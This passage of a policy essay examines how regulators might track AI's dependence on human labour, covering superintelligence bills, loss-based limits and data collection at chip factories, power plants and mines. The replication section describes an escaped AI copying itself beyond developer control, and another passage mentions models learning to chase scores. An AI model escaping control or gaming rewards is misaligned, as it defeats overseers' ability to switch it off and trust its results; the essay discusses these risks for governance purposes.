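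These thresholds still have some value as early warnings. If Cotra is right that automated research comes first and speeds up the rest, a company that reaches its research threshold has evidence that physical automation is getting closer too. But the company still won't know how long physical automation will take, because that depends on the factories and robots that the frameworks leave out.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until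 a new federal agency had written rules.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models have both abilities. If they are right, those models would trigger the ban on the day the bill became law.

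That may suit Sanders and Casar, who want a pause anyway, but a trigger that has already gone off can't separate a more dangerous system from a less dangerous one. Letting any one of six traits set it off also makes false alarms more likely. If regulators had a 10% chance of wrongly finding each trait in a harmless system, and their errors were independent, they would ban the system about 47% of the time. Requiring two traits would cut that to about 11%, but regulators would also miss dangerous systems more often. If each trait had a 50% chance of showing up in a dangerous system, requiring two instead of one would lower the chance of catching it from 98% to 89%.

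The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its odds in the Republican-controlled Congress as long. President Trump told the United Nations that month that his government would only encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, and Reason reports that he hopes some Republicans might support it.

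An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes slightly closer to covering the physical side of self-sufficiency. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would have the government assess systems that can operate by themselves for long periods and modify themselves to escape human control. The bill also calls for a plan to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. This monitoring could show how many chips an AI developer uses, but not how many people those chips depend on.

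None of these frameworks and bills measures AI's physical dependence on human labour. This is understandable, because the laboratories can test their own models but can't inspect a mine. Still, it means governments have no agreed warning that AI will soon stop needing human workers.

### Copying software is not self-sufficiency

The software threshold that sounds most like self-sufficiency is autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it as a dangerous capability alongside deception and power seeking. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts it in a group of capabilities for further research, below the three that OpenAI formally tracks.

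A copy of an AI model is a file that can't run without a chip. An AI that copied itself a million times would still need chips that people had made, in buildings that people powered and repaired, so the copying would not reduce the minimum workforce.

Replication matters for a different reason, which is that it could begin the process that ends in self-sufficiency. Copies outside a developer's control would be harder to switch off, and an escaped AI could start to work on its physical needs. Cotra suggests asking how a hostile AI would eventually become self-sufficient, then watching for signs that current models are moving towards this. A trigger for replication should lead to a security response within hours or days, while a trigger based on supporting workers can allow years because it tracks changes in industry.

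### How a single measure misled

In late November 2026, the leading laboratories began arguing publicly about how to measure AI progress in order to slow it down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and loss is its logarithm. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

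On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI called perplexity, combined with other tests, the most promising basis for these limits. It wanted the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people could monitor the AI.

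Loss is attractive as a trigger because it might warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. But a trigger should start from a known harm, and nobody can say which level of loss leads to which harm.

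Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison, which uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks.

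| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

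A company could game the limit by stopping pretraining just short of the agreed level and making up the difference with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that risky in itself, because badly designed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic also worries, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The limit might then delay progress for a while and speed it up afterwards.

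Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI, for example, measured its figures on its own code. A company that could choose its own test might make a model look weaker than it was. These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

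Pachocki had conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the caveats in his essay, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the failure to count progress outside pretraining. He also noted that loss can't fall below some unknown floor. As models approach it, smaller drops in loss would correspond to larger gains in ability, so a regulator would need to space later limits more closely. The bigger practical gap is that, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his proposal does not specify which safety milestone would allow companies to pass the first limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

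Computing power has similarly misled lawmakers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many planned laws relied on the assumption that more pretraining was the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

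Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the laboratories, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. Capability scores have flaws too. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ because the size of each step on both scales depends on their builders' assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 160 to 170.

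Kaplan's combination is still the better proposal, because a company would find it harder to manipulate all the measures at once. A trigger for physical dependence is likely to be open to manipulation too. If it were based on the number of people employed in AI production, a company could avoid setting it off by paying thousands of people to watch machines that could run without them. If it were based on the number of people on site, the company could look far more automated than it was by having workers steer its robots from an office elsewhere.

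### Who could collect the data

A usable record for each site would contain the hours of human work per unit of output, the number of people who must be present, how often machines need help, and the longest time the site has run without anyone intervening. Companies already hold much of this information, because they pay the workers and log the faults.

| Part of the stack | Who could collect the data | How an inspector could check it |
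|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | TSMC and its rivals, with ASML and other equipment makers | Compare payroll and entry records with the equipment makers' repair logs |
| Power | Plant owners and grid operators such as PJM | Compare staffing and alarm logs with the electricity generated |
| Mining | Mine owners and safety regulators | Visit without notice and compare shift records with output |

Mining may be the easiest place to start in the United States, because mine operators, including those at the Spruce Pine quartz mines, already report their employees and hours to the federal mine-safety agency every quarter. Chip factories would be harder. Taiwan's government could require TSMC to report, and foreign governments that subsidise its factories could make reporting a condition of funding, but the company would rightly worry about its trade secrets.

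ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. At chip factories, inspectors could see the raw records but publish only an index, such as hours of human work per wafer compared with 2026. The index would be enough for the policy trigger and would reveal little to rivals.

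METR was there by invitation, and a company with something to hide might not invite it. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a call by the safety organisation Apollo Research for companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. The same duty could extend to chip factories and power stations.

Inspectors would also need to start before the trigger matters, because without a record of how many people a factory needed in 2026, nobody will be able to confirm a fall by 2030. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's announced six-week delay to a training run, which nobody outside the company can confirm because nobody outside saw the original date. The same article gives a reason to put such figures in companies' financial filings, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that had told investors how much it had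 automated would then find it harder to tell a regulator that its workers were indispensable.

Physical sites are harder to hide than laboratories. Advanced chip factories are few and enormous, and entry records show how many people work at each one. But those records don't show how many people a factory needs, so estimating the minimum workforce would still require trial runs without people. Inspectors would also have to record remote connections during these runs and check how many spare parts the company had put within the robots' reach beforehand.

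### Keeping people in the stack on purpose

Governments could try to preserve AI's need for people instead of watching it disappear. Casar's suggested ban on recursive self-improvement would in effect keep people in AI research. A comparable rule for the physical infrastructure behind AI might require that people carry out certain repairs on lithography machines or restart power plants. Nobody seems to have worked out such a rule in detail.

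The wages would be affordable. Keeping 240,000 workers at $100,000 a year would cost $24 billion a year, about 3% of the largest technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The lost growth could cost much more. If a fully automated industry doubled every year and one that relied on people grew by 50% a year, the automated one would be more than four times as large after five years. People would also keep doing dangerous jobs that robots could have taken over, in mines and on power lines.

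That difference in growth is also the incentive to cheat. Cotra already expects companies to race to automate, and a rule that held back only some of them would reward the others. ChinaTalk's reassuring estimate doesn't apply here because it depends partly on Chinese companies learning from American models. China can build robot factories without waiting for America and, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, builds factories much faster than most Western countries. An agreement would have to include China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and probably South Korea and Japan.

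The rule would also have to preserve real dependence. If robots could take over a job within a week, a law that reserved it for people would keep them employed, but removing them would hardly reduce output. To avoid that, companies would have to leave some capability undeveloped, for example by not training AI on recordings of the engineers who repair EUV machines. A commercial rival, or a government worried about strikes and epidemics, would have strong reasons to develop it anyway. The few engineers who kept the knowledge would also become obvious targets for anyone who wanted to control AI, and a weak point in its supply.

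A general requirement to employ people throughout the AI supply chain therefore looks unlikely to be worth its cost. A narrow requirement is more likely to work at stages where one or two companies supply the world and inspectors could watch a handful of sites. ASML's production of lithography machines is the clearest candidate. Even there, the rule would delay AI self-sufficiency only until somebody built an equivalent machine or an AI found a way to make chips without one.
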